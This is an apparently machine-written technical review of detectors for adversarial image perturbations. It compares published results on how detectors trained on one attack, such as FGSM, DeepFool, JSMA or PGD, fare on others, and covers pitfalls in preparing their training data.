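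One ImageNet detector trained on an iterative attack with a small L2 budget learned nothing, and its accuracy stayed at 50%. Another detector, trained on the same attack with three times the budget, reached 78% on the small-budget images, so those images contained a recognisable pattern that the first detector's training had failed to find. A poor result may therefore reflect the training procedure more than the attack.

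Metzen and colleagues explain their detectors' success using Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries. In this account, an attack pushes an image off the sheet of natural images, and the detector can learn to recognise movement towards a nearby boundary. This works only if the attack chooses its directions consistently. An attack that chose at random among many equally effective perturbations would be harder to learn to detect, and Metzen and colleagues suggest that future attackers could do this.

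### A separate classifier that reads the pixels

In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) used a detector that does not need the target classifier's activations. They trained a classifier on clean images, attacked it to make altered copies of the training and test images, and trained a second network to separate the copies from the originals. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

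The second network correctly identified at least 99% of the clean test images and practically all of the images altered with FGSM or its targeted form, in every dataset. Gong and colleagues report more than 99% accuracy for a detector trained and tested on JSMA. Accuracy on altered images was always close to either 100% or zero. The detectors had apparently learned a pattern that was present in all of an attack's images or in none.

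The detectors respond to the perturbation, whether or not the attack succeeds. The CIFAR-10 classifier still labelled 15% of the altered test images correctly, and the SVHN classifier 25%, but the detectors flagged practically all of those images too. This would suit an operator who wants to know about every attempted attack, but one who only wants to stop wrong labels would reject images that the classifier handles correctly.

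### An extra class for adversarial images

Grosse and colleagues built detection into the classifier by adding an eleventh class, for adversarial images, to the usual ten for MNIST. They trained an ordinary classifier, attacked it to make adversarial versions of the training images, and then trained a new classifier on the clean and adversarial images together. Each batch contained two clean images for every adversarial one.

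The new network has different weights from the old one, so the attacks have to be rerun on it. Grosse and colleagues did this for their main tests, so their detector was trained on perturbations made for the old network and tested on perturbations made for the new one. Metzen and colleagues' detector had an easier task because its training and test perturbations were both made for the same frozen classifier.

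An eleven-class network can flag an attack image, give it the correct digit, or give it a wrong digit. A network trained on FGSM images with ε = 0.275 flagged 99.91% of those with ε = 0.28 and mislabelled 0.08%. A network trained on JSMA images flagged 83.76% of JSMA images and mislabelled 16.22%. JSMA digits are statistically closer to clean ones, which probably explains part of the gap.

Because the extra class changes the classifier, accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the network put about 0.5% of clean digits in the adversarial class. When Grosse and colleagues trained on JSMA images, the network put many of the clean digits it got wrong in that class. They suggest that JSMA images lie between the ordinary classes, where badly written digits may also lie.

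| | Metzen and colleagues | Gong and colleagues | Grosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Small network attached to the classifier | Separate network | Extra class in the classifier |
| Input | Activations of one layer | Pixels | Pixels |
| Training attacks | FGSM, iterative, DeepFool | FGSM and its targeted form, JSMA | FGSM, JSMA |
| Clean to adversarial images | 1:1 | 1:1 | 2:1 |
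| Same-attack result | Over 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for strong attacks | Over 99% accuracy | 99.9% of FGSM and 84% of JSMA digits flagged |
| Effect on the classifier | None | None | Slightly less accurate on clean images |

The results don't show which designs work better, because the studies used different perturbation budgets, images and metrics. For example, Gong and colleagues used an ε of 0.03, or nearly 8 grey levels, in one CIFAR-10 test, while Metzen and colleagues used at most 4 grey levels.

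Recent detectors continue two of these approaches. Ben Hmida and Khan record activations throughout the classifier, turn them into graphs and train a network on those graphs. Yang and colleagues use only the image, computing 51 numbers that describe its frequencies, edges and textures. They feed these numbers to a small conventional classifier, which reached 99.75% accuracy when trained and tested on FGSM.

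### Preparing the training images

Whatever the design, the detector can only be as good as its training images. A careful procedure has eight steps:

1. Start with images that the target classifier labels correctly.
2. Run the attack on each one, and record the settings and the library version.
3. Drop the altered images that still get the correct label.
4. Clip the remaining images to the permitted range and round them to whole grey levels.
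5. Classify the rounded images, and drop any that have gone back to the correct label.
6. Balance the classes by pairing each surviving image with its clean original.
7. Split the images into training, validation and test sets, keeping all versions of one original in the same set.
8. Train the detector, adjust it on the validation set, and use the test set only at the end.

The first step matters most for DeepFool, which moves an image away from the label the classifier gives it. If the classifier already labels a cat "dog", DeepFool may push the image back to "cat", and the builder would record a correctly labelled image as adversarial. Some versions of the attack return the image unchanged if its label is already wrong. Metzen and colleagues altered every test image, including the roughly 870 that their classifier already got wrong.

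Researchers differ on whether to drop failed attacks. Gong and colleagues kept them. Metzen and colleagues also kept them in their main tests, but dropped them when testing against an attacker who knows about the detector, because such an attacker could evade it by leaving the image unchanged. *Learning to Verify* kept 1,000 successful examples for each evaluation, all within the perturbation budget.

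A builder who removes failed attacks from the training set should also remove the clean images they were made from. Attacks succeed more often on images close to the classifier's decision boundary, such as a 4 that looks a little like a 9. Removing only the failed attacks would therefore leave more ambiguous digits in the adversarial half than in the clean half, and the detector could score well by learning to flag ambiguous digits as adversarial.

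Training on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images is convenient, but most real traffic is not balanced this way. A detector trained like this might give an image a 90% probability of being adversarial. If only one image in 1,000 is adversarial in use, the probability given the same evidence is less than 1%. The usual remedy is to choose the threshold after training, using clean images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets the threshold to give a false-positive rate of 2%, and *Learning to Verify* uses 5%.

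Splitting by source image prevents leakage, in which information about the test images reaches the detector during training. If a builder shuffles the FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool copies of all the photographs together before splitting them, the detector might be trained on the FGSM and JSMA copies of one cat photograph and tested on the DeepFool copy. It could then recognise the cat and label the copy adversarial without having learned anything about DeepFool. Ben Hmida and Khan avoid this by assigning each source image to a single set.

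Detectors that read activations are subject to another kind of leakage. Classifiers are often more confident about images they were trained on, so their activations for those images can differ from their activations for new ones. Metzen and colleagues trained the classifier and the detector on the same 45,000 images. They tested on new images, so the overlap could not inflate their scores, but the detector might have done better if it had been trained on images not used to train the classifier.

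### Perturbations that rounding erases

Steps 4 and 5 can remove a surprising number of DeepFool images. In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, DeepFool's perturbations for GoogLeNet had an average relative L2 size of 0.0019. This means the root-mean-square change to a pixel value is 0.0019 times the root-mean-square pixel value. Even in a completely white image, where every value is 255, this is 0.0019 × 255 = 0.48 grey levels. In an image with a root-mean-square value of 130, it is about 0.25.

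Rounding pixel values to the nearest whole level removes any change smaller than half a level and enlarges some of the others. A pixel value that DeepFool raises from 100 to 100.3 goes back to 100, while one that it raises to 100.7 becomes 101. The resulting perturbation is sparser and rougher, and may no longer fool the classifier.

Skipping the second check leaves images in the adversarial class that are harmless or even identical to their originals. Suppose a quarter of 1,000 DeepFool images return exactly to their originals. The dataset then contains 250 pairs of identical images with opposite labels, and a detector can get only one of each pair right. Even if it classifies every other image correctly, it will score only 87.5%, and the builder might conclude that DeepFool is hard to detect.

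If too few images still fool the classifier after rounding, the builder can increase the overshoot, which Foolbox sets to 2% by default. This moves the images further past the decision boundary, so their perturbations are no longer nearly minimal, as DeepFool's are meant to be. Leaving the images unrounded makes sense only if a real attacker could send fractional pixel values to the classifier. If an attacker can only upload ordinary image files, the attacker's images will be rounded too.

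### Detectors that learn traces of the file

Unrounded images can also make detection look too easy. Every value in a clean eight-bit image is a whole grey level. FGSM with ε = 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale changes each value by 7.65 levels, so nearly every altered value falls between two whole levels. A detector could separate the classes perfectly by looking for fractions, but it would fail once someone saved the altered images in an ordinary eight-bit file.

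Grosse and colleagues encountered an extreme case of this problem outside image recognition. They applied FGSM to Android apps from the DREBIN malware collection, with each app described by a list of 0s and 1s. FGSM produced values in between, which they point out makes its output easy to detect.

Gong and colleagues' procedure includes no rounding step, so their adversarial images have fractional pixel values. These fractions can't fully explain the near-perfect scores, because a detector trained with ε = 0.03 caught only 0.3% of images made with ε = 0.01, which also have fractional values. That detector must also have been sensitive to the size of the change.

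Other traces come from handling the two classes differently. If the builder saves only the altered images as JPEG files, those images go through one more round of lossy compression than the clean ones. If the attack program resizes photographs with a different method from the one used for the clean set, the detector can learn to recognise the resizing.

The simplest precaution is to run the clean images through the same program with the perturbation set to zero. A detector trained to separate these processed images from the untouched clean ones should have an accuracy close to 50%. A much higher accuracy means that the program itself leaves a detectable trace. Metzen and colleagues included a similar baseline, an "adversary" that changes nothing, in their comparison.

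Some shortcuts come from the attack itself, so careful file handling can't remove them. FGSM with ε = 0.275 turns many of a digit's black background pixels to exactly 70 on the 255 scale, a grey that clean digits rarely contain in such large amounts. The effect is subtler in photographs. In *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Corbino (2026) measured the fine-grained roughness of a standard picture of peppers before and after attacks with ε = 16/255. FGSM multiplied the roughness by 4.1 to 5.0, and PGD by about 2. An equally strong but smooth perturbation changed it by less than 1%.

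Corbino tested a single picture, but the result shows how a detector could do well on FGSM by measuring roughness alone. Roughness is a real property of FGSM images, so the detector's score on that attack would be valid. But measuring roughness would not help it detect an attack that made smooth changes.

### Fixed budgets and budgets fitted to each image

A fixed perturbation budget pushes some images well past the decision boundary and fails to get others across it. Fitting the budget to each image puts them all just across.

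Fixed budgets are simple and suit an attacker with a known limit. However, they make every FGSM perturbation the same size, and the detector may learn that size instead of something more general. A large budget may also make the task too easy. Grosse and colleagues' detection rate for FGSM digits rose from 99.78% at ε = 0.2 to 100% above 0.5. Ben Hmida and Khan allowed changes of up to 0.3 on CIFAR-10, nearly ten times the budget of 8/255 in Tramèr's comparison. They call this setting relatively strong, and their same-attack scores of more than 96% are weak evidence of how well their detector would handle smaller perturbations.

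Fitting the budget to each image gives smaller perturbations and usually makes detection harder. With FGSM this takes little extra computation, because the program computes the gradient at the clean image once and then needs only a forward pass for each ε it tries. It should try small values first, since a larger step sometimes restores the correct label. DeepFool fits its perturbation to the image automatically, and Metzen and colleagues' limit of 6 levels combines fitted and fixed budgets.

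When an adversarial image has only just crossed a decision boundary, the classifier's two highest scores are nearly tied, which is unusual for a clean photograph. A detector trained on the classifier's activations for such images may learn to look for near ties as a shortcut. It would then flag clean images that are ambiguous and miss adversarial images on which the classifier is confident.

A detector trained on large perturbations tends to miss small ones. For adversarial training, Kurakin and colleagues recommend drawing a random perturbation size for each image, and doing the same when training a detector keeps it from depending on one size.

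### What large perturbations did to classifiers

The closest thing to a direct test of perturbation size comes from training classifiers. Besides the Network in Network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained three other networks on altered images alone. They halved the learning rate and did not update the perturbations as each network changed. The table gives the error rates on clean test images:

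| Network | Before | After DeepFool images | After FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Training on DeepFool images lowered the error rate slightly in every case, while training on FGSM images raised it a lot. The DeepFool images also made the networks harder to fool, increasing the average perturbation needed to change a label by about 50% on MNIST and 40% for the Network in Network. Training on FGSM images sometimes reduced that perturbation.

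Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the problem to the size of FGSM's perturbations, and compare it to training on photographs rotated or stretched too far.

Their test with doubled and tripled DeepFool perturbations supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because it measured robustness rather than the error rate on clean images. FGSM's perturbations for the Network in Network were also about five times as long as DeepFool's, beyond the range they tested, and the two attacks push images in different directions. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training with FGSM reduced the error rate on clean MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Their training loss combined clean and altered images, which probably protected the network's accuracy on clean ones.

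A detector's training set also contains clean images, and its labels stay correct even when a perturbation is large. A 1 that has been altered into a 7 is a bad training example for a digit classifier, but a detector's training set can still reasonably label it "adversarial". Oversized perturbations are therefore unlikely to harm a detector in the way they harmed these classifiers. The greater risk is that they may make the task too easy for the detector to learn to recognise subtle changes.

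## How detectors do on attacks they were not trained on

People who install a detector rarely know which attack it will face, so its accuracy on attacks it was not trained on (cross-attack accuracy) matters more than its accuracy on the attack used in training (same-attack accuracy). Published cross-attack results range from perfect to no better than guessing, and a few are far worse than guessing.

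### One attack at different budgets

An attacker using the training attack can still change its perturbation budget, ε. Detectors usually work when the budget is larger than in training, but not when it is smaller. On CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained at a small ε worked reasonably well at larger values, while those trained at a large ε did badly at smaller ones. Gong and colleagues' detector, trained on FGSM images with ε = 0.03, caught every FGSM image at 0.1 and 0.3 but missed almost all of those at 0.01.

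Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, tried every combination of four budgets. Their detector takes in the image together with a saliency map, which here is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the pixels. These are its accuracies for FGSM on CIFAR-10:

| Training ε | Tested at 1 | Tested at 2 | Tested at 3 | Tested at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
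| 1 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A detector trained at ε = 4 scored perfectly at ε = 4 but did little better than chance at ε = 1. Training at ε = 1 gave a score of about 0.9 at every ε, so it is the safest choice when the attacker's ε is unknown, though it is somewhat less accurate on large perturbations than training on them directly.

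A training budget can also be too small for the detector to learn from. Metzen and colleagues' ImageNet detector learned nothing when trained on the iterative attack with an L2 budget of 400, but reached 78% on the same images when trained at 1,200. Zhang and colleagues found a milder effect with the same kind of attack on their own choice of ten ImageNet classes. Training at the smallest of three budgets gave 0.75 at that budget and 0.69 at the largest. Training at the largest gave 0.79 at the smallest and 0.92 at the largest.

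### Between FGSM and DeepFool

Metzen and colleagues also tested each of their ImageNet detectors on the other attacks. Each row of this table is one detector, and the figures are accuracies:

| Training attack | FGSM | Iterative, L∞ | Iterative, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Iterative, L∞ | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
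| Iterative, L2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| DeepFool, L2 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The detector trained on FGSM scored only 0.61 on the L2 version of DeepFool, while the detector trained on L2 DeepFool scored 0.84 on FGSM. Both DeepFool detectors scored at least 0.81 on every attack they were tested on. Transfer also depended on how perturbation size was measured. The FGSM detector did much better on the L∞ version of DeepFool, whose steps resemble FGSM's, than on the L2 version. Metzen and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. They consider an attack stronger if it fools the classifier more often and is harder to detect.

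Their CIFAR-10 results don't fit this table well. The detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly to other attacks, while those trained on the iterative attack did relatively well on DeepFool and also worked on FGSM. Detectors trained on FGSM did not work on the iterative attack.

Metzen and colleagues do not explain the conflict. One possible cause is where they attached the detectors. On CIFAR-10, the DeepFool detectors read a later layer than the others did, and a later layer may preserve less of the fine pattern that FGSM leaves. On ImageNet, every detector read the same layer. The DeepFool perturbations may also have differed. On ImageNet they could change pixel values by up to 6 grey levels, and perturbations that large could have more in common with FGSM's. The classifier was also different, so we can't tell from the two experiments which difference was responsible.

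The ImageNet figures come from only 500 clean test images and their altered copies, so they have a margin of error of roughly 3 to 4 percentage points either way. The choice of test images could explain a gap of one or two points, but not the gap between 0.61 and 0.84. The margin does not include chance variation in training, which can evidently be large, since one detector learned nothing.

It would be rash to pick DeepFool as a training attack on the strength of this table alone.

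### A detector that compares two classifiers

Monteiro and colleagues got much more even results from a detector that uses only the class probabilities from two image-classification networks, not the pixels. They trained the two networks, which had different designs, on the same task and fed both sets of probabilities, 20 numbers in all, to a support vector machine (SVM), a conventional type of classifier. An image altered to fool one network often affects the other differently, so disagreement between them suggests an attack. To make each altered image, Monteiro and colleagues attacked one of the two networks, chosen at random.

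In this table, the first accuracy in each cell is for MNIST and the second for CIFAR-10:

| Training attack | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.78 / 0.93 | 0.87 / 0.89 |
| JSMA | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.91 / 0.90 |
| DeepFool | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

The choice of training attack made little difference on CIFAR-10, where every score was between 0.89 and 0.93. It mattered more on MNIST, where a detector trained on FGSM scored only 0.78 on JSMA, while one trained on JSMA scored 0.91 on FGSM.

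Other detectors were trained on images with enough blur or noise added to make the classifier err. Training on blur was nearly useless on MNIST, with accuracies of 0.54 on DeepFool and 0.55 on JSMA. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, worked surprisingly well there, with accuracies of 0.91 on FGSM and 0.84 on DeepFool. Accuracy was only 0.76 on JSMA, although its perturbations look the most like salt-and-pepper noise. The detector can't use that resemblance because it receives only class probabilities.

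Monteiro and colleagues took their test images from the classifiers' training data, and two networks will agree on nearly all such images. On new CIFAR-10 images each network is wrong about 8% of the time, so clean images would probably cause more disagreement and more false alarms than in these tests. An attacker could also try to fool both networks in the same way, which would remove the disagreement that the detector relies on.

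### FGSM, JSMA and other sparse attacks

Detectors that take pixels as input have generalized less well between FGSM and JSMA. Gong and colleagues trained detectors that were nearly perfect on the attack used in training but did badly on the other. They give no figure for this poor performance, but their all-or-nothing results elsewhere suggest that the detectors missed nearly all of the altered images. The FGSM detector did work on the targeted form of FGSM. Gong and colleagues compare FGSM and JSMA images to CIFAR-10 and SVHN, two unrelated datasets, because nobody expects a model trained on one to work on the other.

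Zhang and colleagues also found that on CIFAR-10, detectors trained on FGSM failed on JSMA and vice versa. Their detectors trained on the iterative attack did well on both.

Transfer between two sparse attacks is much easier. *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (Zuo, Yang and colleagues, 2018) studies JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which both tend to leave isolated pixels with extreme values. The detector first finds small groups of very dark or very bright pixels and paints over them using the surrounding colours. A Siamese network (two identical subnetworks with shared weights) then compares the repaired image with the input image.

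| Training attack | Test attack | Caught on CIFAR-10 | Caught on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Carlini and Wagner's L0 | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 | JSMA | 98.7% | 95.4% |

The two attacks targeted different classifiers, so the detector also worked across a change of target. On CIFAR-10, the detector trained on JSMA caught more of the Carlini and Wagner images than the one trained on them, which caught 97.1%. These figures are shares of adversarial images caught, not accuracies, and Zuo and colleagues give no false-positive rates for the transfer tests. They did not test the detector on FGSM or DeepFool, whose perturbations rarely leave isolated extreme pixels.

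### Perfect transfer on medical images

The best cross-attack results are on medical images. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers for retina photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs. They used FGSM, the iterative gradient sign attack, PGD and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Detectors trained on either FGSM or PGD had an AUC of 1.00 on every other attack, for all three kinds of image.

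Ma and colleagues think medical images are a special case because a network trained on them learns rather simple features, and its inner layers respond to only a small part of the image. An attack causes responses elsewhere, which stand out. In a photograph of a cat, much of the image already produces strong responses, so a small distortion is harder to detect.

All four attacks obeyed an L∞ limit, so the experiment doesn't show how well detectors handle JSMA or DeepFool. The transfer test also used the same images for training and testing, so a detector could avoid all false alarms by memorising the clean images, even if it had learned nothing about attacks.

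How much this matters depends on which detector produced the perfect scores, and the paper is inconsistent about that. According to the results table, it was a random forest that reads the classifier's activations. The random forest scored at least 0.98 on separate images in the same-attack tests, so 1.00 is only a small improvement. According to the text, it was an SVM that reads a coarser version of the activations, and its same-attack scores went as low as 0.87. If it was the SVM, memorisation seems a likely reason for the perfect scores.

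### Transfer failures and attacks that are simply hard

A low cross-attack score doesn't always mean that transfer failed. The detector might have done just as badly after training on the test attack.

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) trained four detectors on FGSM and tested them on JSMA and DeepFool, among other attacks. All four used the classifier's activations. On CIFAR-10, every detector had an AUC of about 0.95 or higher on both unseen attacks, and three of the four detected those attacks better than FGSM.

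Detection was much harder on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. A detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an estimate of how many dimensions the data fill around a given image, scored 0.52 on DeepFool, which is close to chance. It got the same score whether it was trained on FGSM or on DeepFool, so the choice of training attack was not the problem. A nearest-neighbour detector called DkNN did lose performance in transfer to DeepFool, scoring 0.62 after training on FGSM and 0.77 after training on DeepFool. On JSMA it lost almost nothing (0.832 against 0.835). DkNN gives the fairer comparison because it used the same layer in both tests, while the LID detector used one layer in the transfer test and all of them in the same-attack test.

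Results for the same method can also vary widely between papers. In Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the LID detector trained on FGSM scored 0.98 on Carlini and Wagner's attack. In *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019), a LID detector with the same training attack and dataset scored 0.66. The classifier, the layers and the attack settings can all change the result, so a single cross-attack figure is weak evidence.

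### Perturbation size and the threshold

Why is transfer so often better in one direction than in the other? Perturbation size is the obvious candidate. Suppose that a detector gives each image a single score, which tends to be higher for larger perturbations. The scores have an average of 0 for clean images, 1.5 for DeepFool images and 4 for FGSM images. Each group follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. (These numbers are invented.)

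Training sets the threshold about halfway between the clean images and the adversarial ones, which means 2 for FGSM and 0.75 for DeepFool.

| Training attack | Threshold | FGSM images caught | DeepFool images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 98% | 31% | 2% |
| DeepFool | 0.75 | 99.9% | 77% | 23% |

The detector trained on FGSM is 64% accurate on DeepFool, and the one trained on DeepFool is 89% accurate on FGSM. These results are close to Metzen and colleagues' 61% and 84%. The two detectors compute identical scores and differ only in the threshold. The detector trained on DeepFool transfers better, but it also flags ten times as many clean images as the one trained on FGSM.

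If only the threshold is wrong, accuracy should fall while the AUC stays high. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) describes such a case, in which a detector trained on FGSM ranked weak PGD images correctly but missed them at the usual threshold of 0.5. It would have been over 99% accurate at a threshold of 0.001.

Yang and colleagues report a similar gap between AUC and accuracy. One of their detectors, trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack and tested on DAmageNet, had an AUC of 0.99 but an accuracy of only 86%. In both cases a better threshold would solve most of the problem, but finding one requires some idea of how the detector will score images from the unseen attack.

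Perturbation size can't be the whole explanation. If it were, detectors would fail only when trained on large perturbations and tested on small ones, but Gong and colleagues' detectors failed in both directions between FGSM and JSMA. Monteiro and colleagues' figures don't fit either. On MNIST, DeepFool's mean squared error was half of JSMA's, yet the detector trained on FGSM did better on DeepFool (0.87) than on JSMA (0.78). On CIFAR-10, the iterative attack's error was 57 times smaller than FGSM's, yet the FGSM detector still scored 0.92 on it.

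### Regular patterns

A different explanation comes from Metzen and colleagues' idea that detectors rely on an attack choosing perturbations in a consistent way. If so, a detector should work on a new attack that chooses perturbations the same way as the training attack.

*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) uses a Fourier transform to break FGSM perturbations down into waves of different frequencies. On average, nearly all of the perturbations' strength lay in the frequencies to which the network was most sensitive. A detector that learned to recognise those frequencies should also catch other attacks that exploit them.

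*SpectralDefense* (2021) describes a detector that reads the strength of each frequency in the image. After training on FGSM, it had an AUC of 0.97 on the iterative attack and 0.98 on PGD. In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023), one detector trained on the fast gradient method recognised close variants of that method but failed on the other attacks tested. The paper's own detector, trained on the same attack, generalised much further.

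Shared patterns explain why training a detector on FGSM helps it detect targeted FGSM, why training on one sparse attack helps with another, and why training on FGSM doesn't help with JSMA, or the reverse. They explain less clearly why transfer sometimes works in only one direction, since a pattern shared by two attacks should help in both. A detector may learn the easiest pattern that solves its training task. FGSM images contain a very easy one that DeepFool images lack. A detector trained on DeepFool has to find a subtler pattern, which FGSM images may also contain.

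In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020), detectors trained on FGSM had AUCs above 0.99 on FGSM, but between 0.71 and 0.93 on DeepFool. The paper suggests there may be a trade-off between fitting the training attack perfectly and generalising to other attacks.

### Distance past the boundary

Some detectors do much worse than guessing on an unseen attack. Neither size nor a lack of familiar patterns can easily explain this. A detector that finds no familiar patterns should do about as well as guessing, which gives an AUC of about 0.5.

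*Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (2024) tests detectors trained on FGSM against five other attacks on CIFAR-10. A detector called KDBU had an AUC of 0.03 on PGD, which means that in 97% of pairs of one clean and one PGD image, it gave the clean image the higher score. After training on FGSM, its scores separated the two groups almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. After training on PGD, its AUC was 0.98.

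This is probably because PGD pushes images further past the decision boundary than FGSM does. KDBU partly uses kernel density, which measures how closely an image resembles the training images of the class the classifier assigns to it. An FGSM image often lands just inside the wrong class, where there are few training images. PGD takes many steps, each chosen to increase the loss, and may push an image so far into the wrong class that it looks more typical of that class than clean images do of their own. A detector that has learned to treat atypical images as adversarial will then rate PGD images as less likely to be adversarial than clean images.

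DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so by this explanation, a detector trained on FGSM should detect it well. This held for KDBU, whose AUC on DeepFool was 0.8514 whether it was trained on FGSM or on DeepFool.

EPS, another detector in the same comparison, had an AUC on DeepFool of 0.5836 after training on DeepFool and 0.4164 after training on FGSM. The two figures add up to exactly 1, as they would if the detector relied on one number per image and training only determined whether a high or a low value was treated as a sign of an attack.

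Such reversals are also exceptions to the rule that detectors transfer from stronger attacks to weaker ones. *SpectralDefense* tests the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's activations are from those typical of each class. The detector had an AUC of 1.00 on the iterative attack when trained on FGSM, but only 0.20 on FGSM when trained on the iterative attack. However, *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* reports an AUC of only 0.30 for a Mahalanobis detector trained on FGSM and tested on PGD, compared with 1.00 in *SpectralDefense*. Both papers used CIFAR-10 and similar networks, so the direction of a reversal seems to depend on details of the setup.

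### What the detector reads

The training attack can only teach a detector about evidence that its inputs contain. Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier*, trained two detectors on Carlini and Wagner's attack, using CIFAR-10. One was the Mahalanobis detector. The other, their own, compares the class scores of an ordinary classifier with those of a robust one, which should agree on clean images. The table gives their accuracies:

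| Detector | Carlini and Wagner (training attack) | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Two classifiers | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The detectors were trained on the same attack but failed on opposite ones. The Mahalanobis detector did far better on FGSM than on the attack it was trained on.

Osakabe and colleagues attribute their detector's poor result on FGSM to the weakness of the attack. At their budget of 8/255, the ordinary classifier still labelled 56% of the FGSM images correctly. The robust classifier usually did too, so there was often no disagreement for the detector to find. Training on FGSM raised the detector's accuracy on it only to 0.74. Counting images that fool neither classifier as misses makes the detector look worse than it is, because failing to flag them matters little.

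This also explains why Monteiro and colleagues' detector did not have this trouble with FGSM, even though it too compares two classifiers. They adjusted the distortion for each image, so every altered image in their dataset fooled the classifier it targeted.

Detectors that read only the image can struggle with DeepFool even when they are trained on it. The frequency detector in *SpectralDefense* had an AUC of 0.997 on FGSM but only 0.61 on DeepFool, even after training on DeepFool. The same frequency analysis applied to the classifier's activations gave an AUC of 0.62 in the first layers and 0.95 in the last ones. DeepFool's perturbation is faint in the image, but its effect is clear in the last layers. Switching the training attack to DeepFool may therefore do little to improve a detector that reads only pixels.

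### Cross-attack tests since 2024

Recent papers report higher cross-attack scores, but they mostly test different attacks. The highest scores are on attacks closely related to FGSM. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 99.8% for a detector trained on FGSM and tested on other gradient-based attacks, most of them FGSM variants such as MIFGSM and DIFGSM. On TIPIM, which the paper treats as a different kind of attack, the detector's F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) was 84%.

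*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trained a detector on a fast gradient attack and PGD together. The detector was 97.5% accurate on Carlini and Wagner's attack and at least 93.5% accurate on three other attacks. One of the older detectors in the comparison detected only 51% of the Carlini and Wagner images.

| Work | Training attack | Unseen test attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* | FGSM | PGD, Carlini and Wagner, DeepFool, Square, AutoAttack |
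| *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* | Each of eight in turn: FGSM, six relatives and TIPIM | The other seven |
| Yang and colleagues | FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner, or DAmageNet | The other three |
| Ben Hmida and Khan | White-box attacks only, or black-box attacks only | The other kind |
| *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* | PGD | Carlini and Wagner, MI-FGSM, Flow, AutoAttack |
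| *Provable Adversarial Detection* | Fast gradient and PGD together | Carlini and Wagner, and three others |

Square is a black-box attack, and AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks.

Only one of these tests includes DeepFool. Its detectors trained on FGSM had AUCs on DeepFool from 0.42 for EPS to 0.91 for feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues. A combination of feature squeezing and two other detectors reached 0.95. This spread is as wide as any in the older studies, so transfer from FGSM to DeepFool still depends heavily on the detector.

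Yang and colleagues' results suggest that newer detection methods transfer more reliably between gradient attacks. After training on FGSM, their three types of detector averaged between 92% and 98% accuracy on the unseen attacks. Two older methods that they tested in the same way averaged 84% and 85%.

None of the six tests includes JSMA, so the evidence on whether a detector trained on FGSM can detect JSMA, or the reverse, still comes largely from experiments from 2017 to 2022. In those experiments, Gong and colleagues' pixel detector failed in both directions, but several detectors that use the classifier's activations or outputs did well.

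## Training on several attacks or on clean images only

Training a detector on several attacks can make it less dependent on any one of them, as can training it only on clean images and flagging whatever looks unusual. Training on several attacks gives the detector examples of adversarial images, but a new attack may resemble none of them. Training only on clean images doesn't require guessing which attack will be used, but it works only if adversarial images look more unusual than clean ones.

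### Choosing the attacks

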